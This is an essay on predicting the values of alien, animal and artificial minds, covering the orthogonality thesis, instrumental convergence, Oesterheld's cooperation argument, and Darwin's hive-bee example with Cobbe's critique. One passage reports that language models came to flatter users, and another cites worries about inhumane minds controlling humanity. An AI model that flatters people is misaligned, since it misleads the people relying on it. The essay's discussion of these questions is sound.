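# Imagining alternative minds to predict what non-human intelligences would value

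## What reasoning from alternative minds is and what it is used for

Reasoning from alternative minds is a way of guessing what a non-human intelligence would value. The reasoner imagines a being with a different origin from humans, works out how that origin would shape its values, and draws a conclusion from the result. Biologists and philosophers used the method long before computers existed. Writers on artificial intelligence now rely on it heavily because many of the minds that interest them do not exist yet.

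*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives parents' duty to look after their young as an example of a value that people commonly treat as absolute. Suppose that the females of an intelligent sea species release ten thousand eggs each spring and swim off, and that no adult ever learns which young are its own. Most hatchlings die within a month, and the few survivors join the adults two years later. If these creatures had anything like a moral code, it probably wouldn't include a duty of parents to their own children, because nobody could carry it out. They might think it a duty to keep the spawning grounds clean, or to take in any youngster that reached the shoal. If an adult somehow identified her own daughter and fed her, the others might see it as favoritism, much as people do when a judge hires his nephew.

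The species is invented, and the story about it could be wrong in several places. For example, an animal that never teaches its young might never become clever enough to have duties. A few terms make it easier to find these weak points.

### The terms

An alternative mind is an intelligent being, imagined or real, whose values formed under different conditions than human values did. The egg-scatterers are one example, and a chatbot would be another if it has values. A counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a stated condition had been different. For example, "If human ancestors had scattered their eggs, people today would feel no special duty to their own children" is a bold counterfactual.

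An agent holds a terminal value when it wants something for its own sake, and an instrumental value when it wants something because it helps to get something else. *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of two neighbours who learn carpentry, one because they need a table and the other because they like the work. They behave much the same until someone gives the first a table, which removes that person's reason to continue. Similarly, if the egg-scatterers care about clean spawning grounds only for the sake of their young, they will lose interest in the grounds once they can hatch eggs in tanks. Instrumental values are easier to guess than terminal ones because very different aims often require the same means. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the same supplement, uses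 the comparison of drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all have to refuel.

A value-forming process is whatever gives a mind its values, such as natural selection, culture or machine training. For example, a company might have people rate a chatbot's answers and then adjust the program towards the answers they liked. Natural selection works through selection pressures, which are features of the environment that lead organisms with some inherited traits to leave more descendants than others. Poisonous berries are a selection pressure because animals that spit them out leave more young than animals that swallow them. *Mind design space*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, traces the standard human emotions and senses to selection pressures on human ancestors. Because humans share this past, anyone can predict that a stranger gets sad and angry without having met them.

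An animal spits out a berry because it is bitter, not in order to have more grandchildren. A proxy is something a mind comes to want because it accompanied success in the process that formed the mind, as sweetness in fruit accompanied nourishment. Proxies can mislead, and Heylighen points out that an animal will occasionally eat a sweet fruit that is poisonous, and that selection weeds out only the animals that make such mistakes systematically. The mind ends up wanting the proxy, which makes its values harder to forecast. Pressure in favour of surviving young might leave the egg-scatterers with a love of the young or only of the smell of clean gravel, and a forecaster who knows only the pressure can't tell which.

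### Whether any intelligence can have any goal

This reasoning assumes that an intelligent being could keep wanting what its history led it to want. That assumption is open to doubt, because the egg-scatterers might work out that parents owe their children care if they became intelligent enough.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the opposite view the orthogonality thesis. It holds that intelligence and final goals (Bostrom's term for terminal values) can vary independently, so that in principle almost any degree of intelligence could go with almost any goal. The thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which leaves out wisdom and moral insight. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those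 that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom replies that the man may still plan very well, and that planning ability is what matters for predicting what a mind will do.

The argument for the thesis starts with a mind that could work out how to make huge numbers of tiny titanium cubes if somebody paid it enough. The calculation is the same whoever wants the cubes, so *If Anyone Builds It* argues that there could be another mind that acts on it directly, without being paid. This second mind might know perfectly well what humans call good without being motivated by that knowledge. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* makes the stronger claim that the cube-maker need not be twisted or inefficient, because wanting cubes for their own sake adds no difficulty beyond working out how to get them.

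David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a very intelligent mind might never form them. Bostrom also concedes some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that strongly wants to be stupid, and can rewrite itself, may not stay intelligent for long.

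The exceptions matter less here than the fact that the thesis only concerns what is possible. A footnote in Bostrom's paper warns that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without being easy to build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. Readers often take the thesis to claim much more. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, separates the claim that almost any pairing could exist from the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated, and objects that people defend the first and then reason from the second. In an informal poll for the post, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship. That sample is tiny, and in a reworded poll 10 of 13 chose an answer about possibility,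 so it is unclear how common the confusion is. The distinction is still sound, because the possibility of both a kind egg-scatterer and a cruel one is no reason to think them equally likely.

Heylighen attacks the thesis more directly. A chess player choosing from about 30 moves on each of about 60 turns faces 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, lines of play. No mind can examine them all before deciding which result it prefers. Its values have to guide its attention from the start, so knowledge and values develop together. Heylighen holds that this happened in animals, and that large language models (the programs behind today's chatbots) likewise absorbed both from the same human texts. The chess argument shows that a mind needs some values early in its thinking, but not that those values must be humane, since a cube-maker that attended only to titanium would narrow its search just as well. The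 point about human texts is better, but it concerns which goals a certain kind of machine is likely to have, a question the orthogonality thesis doesn't help answer.

### The space of possible minds

People who accept the thesis often describe a space of possible minds. In 1984 the computer scientist Aaron Sloman published a paper on "the structure of the space of possible minds". He wanted researchers to stop sorting the world into things with minds and things without. According to Ball (2022), Sloman expected a space with many gaps and extremes that included thermostats, amoebae, mice and computer programs, and he asked for a survey of what each sort of system can and can't do. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) also includes extraterrestrials and minds that evolution could have produced but never did.

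The version most common in AI writing comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 description, which *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) quotes. It describes a huge map of possible minds, where a tiny circle holds all humans, a slightly larger one holds all biological life, and the rest is other minds. Bostrom makes the same point by comparing Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. The two seem very different, but their brains are nearly identical, and their minds are close together on the scale of all possible minds.

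Yampolskiy also offers a proof that the space of minds is infinite but countable, meaning that its members could be written in a list. He treats every mind as a program, which is a string of binary digits and therefore a whole number, so the set is countable. It is infinite because a mind whose favourite number is N can be copied with the favourite changed to N + 1, and this step can be repeated forever. The proof works, but it adds little to our understanding of values because the minds it generates differ only in their favourite number.

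The map of possible minds can't show what most minds are like without a weighting, a rule for how much each possible mind counts, and the map doesn't include one. In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) reason that human minds can run only a limited number of the possible cognitive algorithms, and conclude that the majority of possible minds are more intelligent than human ones. But "the majority" has no fixed meaning in an infinite list. Half of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on are even. If the same numbers are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, with two odd numbers before each even one, the even share drops to a third. The share of clever or kind minds depends on the order of the list in the same way.

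Minds are produced by some process, not drawn at random from a list, so any prediction about a mind has to start from the process that produced it. Sloman later paired the space of designs with "niche space", the sets of requirements that a design might have to meet, and asked how the two map onto each other. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy does something similar in a short post of November 2025, *The space of minds*. The post begins with the familiar picture of a space of possible minds, but everything in it that is useful for prediction concerns the pressures that shape them. Animals had to stay alive among rivals, which gave them fear and a taste for status. Language models had to imitate human text, then collect rewards on set tasks, and then please the average user, which led them to flatter.

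### Three kinds of subject

The minds that people reason about fall into three groups, and they differ in how much of the human case carries over.

The alternative minds closest to our own are those of humans with an altered history, as in Charles Darwin's remark about people reared like hive bees. One circumstance changes while nearly everything else about human beings stays the same, so a reasoner can draw heavily on ordinary knowledge of people, but can easily rely on it too much.

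Someone reasoning about other evolved species, on Earth or elsewhere, can no longer assume a human body or human history but can still assume natural selection. Bostrom would not be surprised to find an alien that cared about food, temperature, injury, predators or its offspring, and he thinks a social species might also show loyalty to its own group and resent free-riders. Even this cautious list is not fully reliable, since the egg-scatterers do not care for their offspring.

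Minds that people build or train need not share any of those concerns. Bostrom imagines one whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, and in 2012 he judged that such a mind would be easier to make than one with human values. Such a mind remains possible, but the chatbots built since then don't resemble it much. They learned from an enormous body of human writing, and Heylighen thinks they took in human values along with the language, though as acquired preferences without any drive of their own behind them. The line between built minds and the first group isn't sharp. A faithful software copy of a human brain would be a built mind, yet Bostrom expects it might inherit the motives of the person copied.

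### Three uses

The most philosophical use is to test theories of morality. If any clear thinker can find moral truths, as some people hold, then the egg-scatterers should be able to find them too. If Anyone Builds It presents this dispute through two birds whose species evolved to feel that a nest is correct when it holds a prime number of stones. One bird is sure that aliens with enough time to think would come to see what is wrong with their nests. The other answers that thirteen really is correct, but as the answer to a question that birds are born asking and aliens never ask. A single coherent example of such an alien mind has some force against the theory, however rare such minds would be. It doesn't settle the matter, because a believer in moral truth can reply that the aliens plan brilliantly but are blind to moral truths, and Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence allows for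 that.

Forecasting what a mind will want requires more, because a forecaster has to say what is likely. Bostrom lists three bases for predicting what an artificial mind will want: the goal its designers meant to give it, if they were competent enough to succeed; whatever it inherits from a human template; and the instrumental aims that would serve nearly any goal. Only the third can be used when nothing is known about a mind's origin, and it doesn't predict the mind's terminal values.

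The remaining use is to judge whether a mind's control of the future would be good. Yampolskiy ends by warning about the "inhumanity of most possible minds" and the danger of putting such minds in charge of humanity. The word "most" has the problem described above, though the worry could still be justified without it. Judging a mind's control requires a forecast of what the mind would do and a standard for evaluating it. Suppose we forecast that the egg-scatterers would keep the oceans in beautiful order and never grieve for a particular child. Some people would think that future good and others would think it had lost something precious, and they could disagree even if they accepted all the same facts about the egg-scatterers.

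### Kant's missing comparison

An old objection to reasoning from alternative minds comes from Immanuel Kant, who himself liked imagining aliens. In *The character of the species*, part of his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), Kant asks what is distinctive about human beings. He argues that to characterise a kind of being, we have to place it under a common concept with another known kind and say how the two differ. Humans are rational beings who live on Earth, but we know of no rational beings from anywhere else, so we can't say which human traits come from being rational and which from being human. Kant calls the problem "absolutely insoluble" because solving it would require comparing two rational species, and "experience does not offer us this".

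Kant was less careful in an earlier work, which First Things' *Kantian SciFi* quotes as saying that thinking beings grow more perfect the further their planet is from the Sun, with humans in the middle and the inhabitants of Jupiter and Saturn far above them. In the *Anthropology* itself, a few pages after declaring the problem insoluble, Kant imagines beings on another planet who can only think aloud. Cohen (2008), in *Kant on Anthropology and Alienology*, explains that such beings could never live in peace unless they were as pure as angels, which suggests that the human habit of hiding one's thoughts, though unattractive, helps hold society together. The example works because these beings are otherwise just like people, but since it isolates only one human trait, it can't stand in for the second species that Kant said was missing.

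Other animals offer a comparison for some traits, but humans are still more or less the only example of human-like intelligence, and it is hard to generalize from a sample of one. Karpathy calls language models humanity's "first contact" with a non-animal intelligence, but adds that the comparison is less clear because the models grew out of human writing.

Without the comparison, the best anyone can do is make guesses in an order that allows each one to be shown wrong. The reasoner first writes down what has changed, what stays fixed and which values the change should produce. Darwin's bees are the standard exercise because the example depends on one condition. The reasoner then derives the proxies that selection pressures would leave behind and checks the derivation against species that live under such pressures. Kindness is a good value to test because people disagree about whether other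 evolved minds would have it. Artificial minds come next, since training differs from selection in ways that can break the derivation, and the reasoner assigns probabilities after that. Mistakes of imagination can enter at any stage, so the reasoner must look for them before judging how far to trust the method.

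## State what is changed, what is held fixed and which values are predicted

The question "What if octopuses had founded a civilisation?" does not specify what has changed about octopuses. The Oxford biologist Tim Coulson has suggested that they could become the dominant species after humans. The Jerusalem Post reported his idea along with three obstacles: octopuses live alone, die within about five years and do not care for their young. Anyone predicting what civilised octopuses would value has to decide which of these traits to change and which to hold fixed. The possible combinations make eight different questions, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same answer.

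### Eight questions about octopuses

If all three obstacles stay, there may be no octopus civilisation whose values we could predict. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. It found larger brains in species that live on the sea floor or in shallow water, but no sign that social species have larger brains. An animal can apparently evolve a large brain while living alone, but a civilisation needs more than that. In the mathematical model behind the study, culture takes off as it did in humans only under a narrow set of conditions, where animals rely very heavily on learning from others and have a variety of others to learn from. Octopuses that live alone and sometimes eat each other don't meet those conditions, so each one would have to work everything out again in a year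 or two of life.

If octopuses lived in groups but still died after breeding and did not raise their young, they could copy each other and trade, but hardly any octopus would have known its mother. Any teaching would have to come from adults that had not bred yet. Such a species might value its teachers highly and have no notion of honouring parents. If the octopuses also lived for decades after breeding, there would be old animals with knowledge to pass on. If they raised their young as well, their families would be more or less like human ones. Each change makes prediction easier, because more of what we know about people applies, but it also makes the predictions less relevant to real octopuses.

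The phrase "do not care for their young" is too coarse for octopuses. Robison, Seibel and Drazen (2014), in *Deep-Sea Octopus (Graneledone boreopacifica) Conducts the Longest-Known Egg-Brooding Period of Any Animal*, explain that a female octopus protects and tends her eggs until they hatch, which takes one to three months in most shallow-water species. Octopuses do not care for their young after hatching. Someone who holds both facts fixed might predict a people who would risk their lives for eggs but ignore hatchlings.

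How a change comes about also matters. Shallow-water octopuses usually live for one or two years. According to *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research*, removing an octopus's optic gland prolongs its life but also stops it from caring for its eggs. Some cold-water and deep-sea species live for an estimated seven to ten years with the gland in place. One of them, the species in Robison's title, broods for longer than any other known animal. So "longer-lived octopuses" could mean animals that don't brood at all or animals that brood for an unusually long time.

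*Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) makes a similar point with an example about breakfast. If there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen because the children had finished it, Virmajoki would have eaten bread. If there had been no oatmeal because nobody had gone to the shop, there would probably have been no bread either. Virmajoki thinks people get confused here because they mix up what would follow from the change alone with what would follow in the circumstances most likely to produce it. Both are worth knowing about minds. To find out whether a long life by itself makes a species value its elders, we should change only the lifespan. To guess what real long-lived aliens value, we should imagine the likely circumstances, including whatever else tends to go with a long life.

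There is a similar choice about the effects of a change. Longer life might lead to parental care, and parental care might lead to a sense of duty to children. A reasoner can hold parental care fixed to see what longer life does on its own, or let it change too. Virmajoki holds that neither choice is better in general, as long as the reasoner says which one they made. Traits that nobody mentions cause more trouble. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* warns against projecting properties of our own minds into the bodies of other species, and gives cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) as an example. Unmentioned traits tend to stay as they are in humans, so the octopuses in the story get bored or want privacy for no stated reason.

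### Tests from the study of history

Historians have the same difficulty with claims like "the First World War would not have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo." In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such claims. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015), Levy treats one of these, agreement with known statistics, as part of another, agreement with known theory, which leaves five to consider for minds.

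A clear counterfactual states exactly what has changed, what is supposed to follow and how one leads to the other. For example, Archduke Franz Ferdinand might have survived because the gunman missed entirely, or because the gunman missed him and killed his wife, and Levy notes that the difference could have affected Austria's response. The same test applies to imagined minds. But adding detail can make a prediction less likely to be right. If a story about octopuses has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, the whole story has about a 33% chance. Predicting that octopuses would have some rules about eggs is therefore safer than predicting that they would hold an egg festival every spring.

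The parts of the story also have to be consistent with each other, a requirement called cotenability. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown nearly as fast without railways, partly because somebody would have invented the car sooner. Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology for cars would also have had the technology for railways. The civilisation of solitary octopuses has much the same fault, because whatever let them build up shared knowledge would also end their solitude.

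Virmajoki thinks people can take this test too far. Suppose a colony of bacteria doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. It could not have reached 8,000 at the third count, but we still know that if it had, the next count would have been 16,000. By the same reasoning, we can start with an octopus civilisation and leave its origin unexplained. The solitary version still fails, because a civilisation has to pass on its knowledge in every generation, not only at the start.

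The rule that a counterfactual should change little of the historical record is the one least suited to imagining alternative minds. Levy likes the Sarajevo example because the plot could easily have failed. But the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived over 500 million years ago, and no event that nearly happened would have led octopuses to build cities. *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) separates plausible counterfactuals from "miracle" ones, such as the remark that NATO would not have allowed the slaughter of Bosnians if they had been blue-nosed dolphins. The remark is about NATO's motives, so nobody needs to explain how Bosnians could have been dolphins.

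Most alternative minds are miracles in this sense, and they are likewise useful for working out what a theory implies. The rule hardly applies to forecasts about real aliens, because their history is not an altered version of ours, but it is still useful as practical advice. Virmajoki defends far-fetched changes but grants that they are hard to evaluate without a known case for comparison, so it helps to start with a real species and change only a few things about it.

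Agreement with known theory matters a great deal because nobody can observe the octopus city, so only a theory can connect the change to the value. Lebow complains that international relations has no generally accepted theories. People who reason about evolved minds are somewhat better off, since natural selection is very well established. But how selection produces a particular value is much less clear, so each school of thought could produce counterfactuals to suit itself, as Tetlock and Belkin feared. Someone who believes that large brains evolved to manage social life will probably imagine octopuses with politics, while someone who believes they evolved for finding food may imagine octopuses with a passion for puzzles.

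The best available way to check a prediction about an imagined mind is to test what else its underlying principle implies. No one can observe an octopus city, but a principle such as "animals that never recognise their young do not favour them" also covers fish and frogs, which biologists can observe.

Levy also suggests checking whether something else could have caused the same outcome. Many people see a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as an important cause of escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that Pleikus were like streetcars, because another would be along soon. The same check is useful for imagining minds. Octopuses that never knew their mothers might still come to cherish the young because every workshop needs apprentices. Before predicting that a value would be missing, a reasoner should look for other ways it could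 have arisen.

### Why anyone needed the values of distant aliens

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a more detailed procedure for predicting values. It starts from a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose, without communicating, between giving $2 to every other player and taking $5 for themselves. Each player gets $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone takes. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by taking, so the standard advice is to take. Oesterheld thinks the players should give. People who think alike will probably choose alike, so a player who gives has reason to expect that the others will too.

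If the universe is big enough, it contains many agents whom we can never reach but who reason about such choices much as we do. Oesterheld argues that if we promote their values whenever we can do so with little sacrifice, they are more likely to do the same for ours. Decision theorists who count only what an action causes reject this step, because nothing we do affects those agents. Anyone who accepts it needs to know what the agents want. The part of the paper about how to find this out is useful even to people who reject the rest.

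Oesterheld doesn't think a complete description is necessary, since people manage to help each other without being able to describe their own values in detail. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so that a mind with all of them except boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. Oesterheld partly agrees, but thinks a world of repetitive happiness would still be much better than a world of suffering. He adds that someone who wants to help many species doesn't have to match any one species' values exactly. A guess that misses one species will probably suit another if the values of evolved species fill a compact region, but a near miss may suit nobody if they form small clusters with empty space between them. He sketches both arrangements and says that the positions in them have no factual basis.

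### Which values to predict

Even a full description of the octopuses doesn't settle which of their values to predict. Oesterheld counts the preferences that guide an agent's actions, whether or not the agent would call them moral. These can differ from the preferences it professes. He cites research in which philosophers, and ethicists in particular, were much more likely than other people to condemn eating meat, although their behaviour differed little if at all. He chooses the preferences that guide actions because, in the game, an agent would want strangers to serve the preferences it acts on, so it should do the same for them. Actions are an imperfect guide, however, since someone who puts off work all day may sincerely want to finish it.

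The next choice is whether to predict actual or idealised values. Idealised values are the ones an agent would hold after learning more and reflecting in a way it accepts. Oesterheld describes a thirsty woman who asks to drink from a glass of water without knowing it is poisoned. Her actual preference is to drink the water, but her idealised preference is not to.

Moral arguments are a harder case than poison because they may add no new facts. The order in which people hear them can affect their conclusions, even among philosophers, and some arguments are little better than tricks. Oesterheld would idealise each agent's values in the way that agent would want, but he admits that this solves the problem only in theory, since we don't know what aliens would accept. We may also be tempted to idealise others until they agree with us. To forecast what the octopuses will do next year, we need to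 predict their actual values. Idealised values matter more if the species will have thousands of years to reflect, though it might never do so.

People also care about things differently depending on how far away they are. Oesterheld expects that many people who want cannabis to be legal would be uncomfortable if their own daughter smoked it regularly. He draws on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant or unlikely events abstractly and about close ones in concrete detail. He wants to predict only far values, meaning values about distant things, because we are extremely distant from the agents he hopes to help. He therefore cares how an octopus wants strangers elsewhere to live, but not how it wants its friends to behave. He expects other intelligent species to have a similar split, because every animal has to deal with what is in front of it and a species that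 builds a civilisation also has to plan for distant things.

Oesterheld reports some evidence about human far values from a study by Bain and colleagues, who asked people to imagine society in 2050 after a change such as the legalisation of cannabis or success against climate change. Support for the change was reliably associated only with the expectation that it would make people more caring and moral. Expectations about crime or economic development mattered much less. Oesterheld warns that findings in social psychology often fail to replicate, and that views about future humans may not extend to aliens.

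These choices make the octopus question at least definite enough to have an answer. For example, if octopuses lived in groups and for thirty years after breeding, but still left their young at hatching, would they on reflection act to protect hatchlings in a distant sea?

### Two routes and a combination

Oesterheld sees two main ways to find out what distant agents value. One is to study human values, ideally those of people who accept his kind of cooperation. Very few people do, so he looks at groups that might be sympathetic to it. A survey of philosophers helped little, because their answers to a closely related puzzle correlated only weakly with their other views, at about 0.15 for the strongest correlations. Members of the forum LessWrong overwhelmingly gave the answer that fits his view, and surveys of LessWrong and related communities found that they were mostly liberal and unusually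 concerned about animals. But early enthusiasts may differ from the people who come later, as computer users in 1970 differed from later users, and the sample includes only people from Earth.

The other route is to study the processes that form values, such as biological and cultural evolution, and work out what values they would produce elsewhere. Oesterheld says this would be enough by itself in principle, but in practice the results are probably very hard to predict. Some civilisations may also destroy themselves or never leave their home planet, so their values should count for less, and others may create superintelligent machines whose values differ from those of their makers.

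Oesterheld therefore suggests combining the two. The reasoner starts with human values and considers whether biological and cultural evolution systematically favour each one. A value they favour should be common among evolved minds, while one that came from an accident of human history should be rare. Starting from human values means the reasoner doesn't have to invent whole moralities, and checking them against evolution makes it harder to mistake a local habit for a universal one. But a list of human values leaves out any that humans lack, and he says that reasoners will need another way to come up with those. It is also easy to make up an evolutionary story for anything on the list.

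### Trying the procedure on fairness

Fairness is a good value to try because it appears on most lists of what humans care about. Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph, divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to Haidt and colleagues, conservatives tend to embrace all five, while liberals focus on care and fairness. But the two sides may mean different things by fairness. As Oesterheld notes, a progressive may think large differences in wealth are unfair, while a libertarian thinks redistributing wealth is unfair. It helps to separate reciprocity, meaning the wish to return favours and punish cheats, from any particular rule for dividing things up.

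Reciprocity is a fairly good candidate for a value that social octopuses would hold. Oesterheld observes that holding a grudge is adaptive only for animals that are not solitary and can remember and recognise whoever wronged them. Octopuses as they are would have little use for grudges, but they might have a lot if they lived in groups, could tell each other apart and expected to meet again. They would also need to live long enough, since an animal with a month to live has little to gain from a good reputation. Biologists have formulas for when this kind of cooperation spreads. Culture probably favours reciprocity too, because trade between strangers needs some protection against cheats, although plenty of human societies have prospered through plunder.

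A rule for dividing things up is harder to predict. Progressives and libertarians disagree about it even though they belong to the same species and sometimes the same family, so biological evolution evidently didn't settle it. Human cultures haven't settled it either, and there is no obvious reason why octopus cultures would all choose the same rule.

Even reciprocity may be only a near value. An octopus that hates being cheated by a neighbour might not care at all if one stranger cheats another in a distant ocean. Oesterheld cites a finding by Napier and Luguri that thinking abstractly weakens people's preferences for loyalty, authority and purity, which suggests that fairness may weaken less with distance, though this is limited evidence from one species. The effect of reflection is also hard to predict. An octopus that learned its sense of fairness had evolved to secure repayment might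 keep it anyway, or decide it owed nothing to anyone too weak to repay.

The procedure therefore supports the modest prediction that evolved minds will often resent cheats if they live in groups, recognise each other and interact repeatedly. It gives much weaker support to the claim Oesterheld would need, that such minds want the universe as a whole to be fair.

### The case for widely shared values

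Oesterheld concludes that agents who cooperate in the way he describes should probably focus more on values that many of them share. Suppose that ten species each care equally about fairness and about a sacred reef of their own. Promoting fairness benefits all ten, while protecting one reef benefits only the species that holds it sacred. Loyalty, authority and sanctity may also be common across species, but he argues that they are common only in form. People are loyal to their own group and respect their own authorities, and the other species don't hold one species' reef sacred. He therefore favours spreading care and fairness.

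Oesterheld recognises that the argument has gaps. A species that cared only about its reef would lose from the arrangement, and others might insist on putting their own concerns first. Fairness also has some of the same weakness as loyalty, since people agree on the word more than on what it requires. Oesterheld answers that almost everyone recognises many kinds of unfairness as bad, which seems right for humans. The surveys of sympathetic groups add little support, because their respondents were overwhelmingly liberal, and liberals emphasise care and fairness.

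Oesterheld says in his abstract that we can get "at least weak evidence" about what distant agents want, and he calls what we learn from surveying likely cooperators "very weak evidence". He thinks nobody can currently work out what these agents would favour on abortion, mass surveillance or the death penalty, and some of his advice amounts to making sure that better-informed successors can take up the question. He is more confident that extraterrestrials care less than humans do about the Bible and the United States.

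## Change one condition and trace the result: Darwin's hive bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that human morality grew out of the instincts of social animals. He used an extreme example to show how much morality could depend on the animal. If people were reared under precisely the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. In a real hive, the unmarried females are the workers, who throw out the males, called drones, after the mating season. The mother is the queen, who attacks young queens that might replace her.

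Darwin changes a condition, names the duties that would result and relies on a theory to connect the two, so the passage has the parts a clear counterfactual needs. He makes two claims, and a reader can accept either without the other.

### Two claims about clever bees

Darwin first claims that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came near the human level. Suppose a worker bee eats honey that the larvae needed. The meal ends her hunger, and afterwards she can't vividly recall being hungry. Her attachment to the hive persists, so when she thinks back, a lasting instinct seems to have given way to a weak one, and she feels uneasy. Darwin thought that "ought" begins with this unease. Once the bees had language, they could tell each other how a good bee behaves, and a bee who cared about their approval would listen. Habit would then strengthen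 the feeling.

Second, Darwin claimed that the content of an animal's conscience would depend on its way of life. He pointed out that many animals seem to have a sense of beauty but admire very different things. A sense of right and wrong might vary in the same way.

Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish philosopher and campaigner for women's rights, attacked both claims in her essay "Darwinism in Morals" (1871), which Stone reprints in *Frances Power Cobbe*. Against the first, she argued that Darwin had misdescribed remorse. She said that people who injure a neighbour tend to dislike him more afterwards, rather than feel goodwill as soon as their anger passes. She also imagined two people who each lose a friend at sea. One accidentally caused the friend's death while trying to save him, and feels deep regret but no remorse. The other deliberately held back help out of jealousy, and may feel remorse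 for life but hardly any regret. Cobbe argued that Darwin's theory might explain why we pity someone we have hurt, but not why we feel we have broken a law.

Darwin could reply that public opinion supplies the law, since a bee who has always heard that honey belongs to the larvae will feel more than pity when she steals it. Cobbe partly anticipated this reply by supposing that nobody could ever discover the jealous friend's crime, though a lifetime of other people's disapproval might affect him even then. Her objection still leaves a gap in the forecast, because a clever bee might be sorry about the hungry larvae without thinking that she had done wrong. Humans are the only species known to have gone from being sorry to believing they have done wrong.

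### "No pole at all"

Cobbe objected more strongly to the second claim. She did accept that duties change with circumstances. In a world where nobody needed food, there would be no duty to feed the hungry, and among immortals there could be no murder. She compared morality to geometry. We can prove that a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but a farmer has to measure his field to find out whether it is such a triangle. Likewise, she held, the principle of benevolence is fixed, and we learn from experience what it requires in each case.

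The bees seemed to Cobbe a different matter. Benevolence could not be stretched to cover what the workers do to the drones, so she reasoned that Darwin must mean the principles themselves could be reversed. People had believed that conscience, though it wavers, points to a true pole. Now, she wrote, they were asked to think there was "no pole at all". According to Stone, in *Darwinism and Morality in Frances Power Cobbe (1822–1904)*, Cobbe minded so much because she suspected that evolution had given people a tendency to compete and to trample the weak. If so, morality needs some other source to oppose that tendency. In 1883, a year after Darwin's death, Cobbe repeated her judgement that his doctrine, if generally accepted, would sound the death knell of human virtue.

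Darwin's first answer was friendly, and his wife passed it on in a letter of April 1871, catalogued as *From Emma Darwin to F. P. Cobbe*. He thought the principle of acting for the good of the community and the species would still rule even among intellectual bees. He made much the same point in the second edition of the *Descent*, noting that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community.

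This is closer to Cobbe's view than it first appears, because it gives bees and humans a shared principle. Whether it is the principle she wanted depends on how we describe it. Both species may hold "serve your community", but the bees break "love your neighbour" every autumn, because the drones are neighbours too. Anyone forecasting the values of an alien mind faces the same choice of description. It is fairly safe to predict that a social species will care about its community, but we can't tell from that whether it would let the brothers live.

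The philosopher Henry Sidgwick reviewed Cobbe's book in 1872. He thought Darwin was making the harmless point that different acts promote the general happiness in different conditions, and added that a superior bee would surely look for "a milder solution of the population question". Darwin called the discussion able but doubted the conclusion. He replied that, judging by the customs of many peoples, humans had controlled their own population by killing baby girls, among other means, so there was little reason to expect bees to be milder.

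Lillehammer points out a problem with that reply in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*. If the good of the community makes the bees' killing right, it would also make infanticide right wherever infanticide served the community. Darwin never showed that infanticide didn't serve the community, and he would hardly have approved of it. He had explained how circumstances produce different moral beliefs, but not when they justify those beliefs.

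### Reared like bees, or evolved like bees?

Neither side asked exactly what Darwin had changed. "Reared under the same conditions" most naturally refers to upbringing. On that reading, ordinary human babies grow up in a giant hive, fed by their older sisters and surrounded by idle brothers. They would learn some odd customs, but they would still have human bodies and instincts, and it is hard to see why the girls would come to regard killing their brothers as sacred. If they did, it would take a good deal of teaching.

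Darwin's argument is about instincts that a species inherits, so he more likely meant evolution. On this reading, human ancestors lived for generations under the pressures that shaped bees, and the daughters are born with different feelings. But this changes far more than Darwin's words suggest. Unmarried women can have children, while worker bees cannot mate. The reading leaves open whether the people in the hive also evolved a sterile class, a single mother for thousands of children, and the bees' way of determining sex. Much of what defines a hive is inside the individual bees, and Lillehammer notes that Darwin doesn't separate internal circumstances from external ones.

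One of those inner details turns out to matter a great deal. Darwin couldn't have specified it because he had no theory of genes.

### Brothers, nephews and the number of fathers

A male bee grows from an unfertilised egg, so he has a mother but no father and carries only one set of genes. Females grow from fertilised eggs and carry two sets. Worker bees do not mate, but in many species they can still lay unfertilised eggs, which become sons. A worker can therefore help raise the queen's sons, who are her brothers, or let other workers raise their own sons, who are her nephews.

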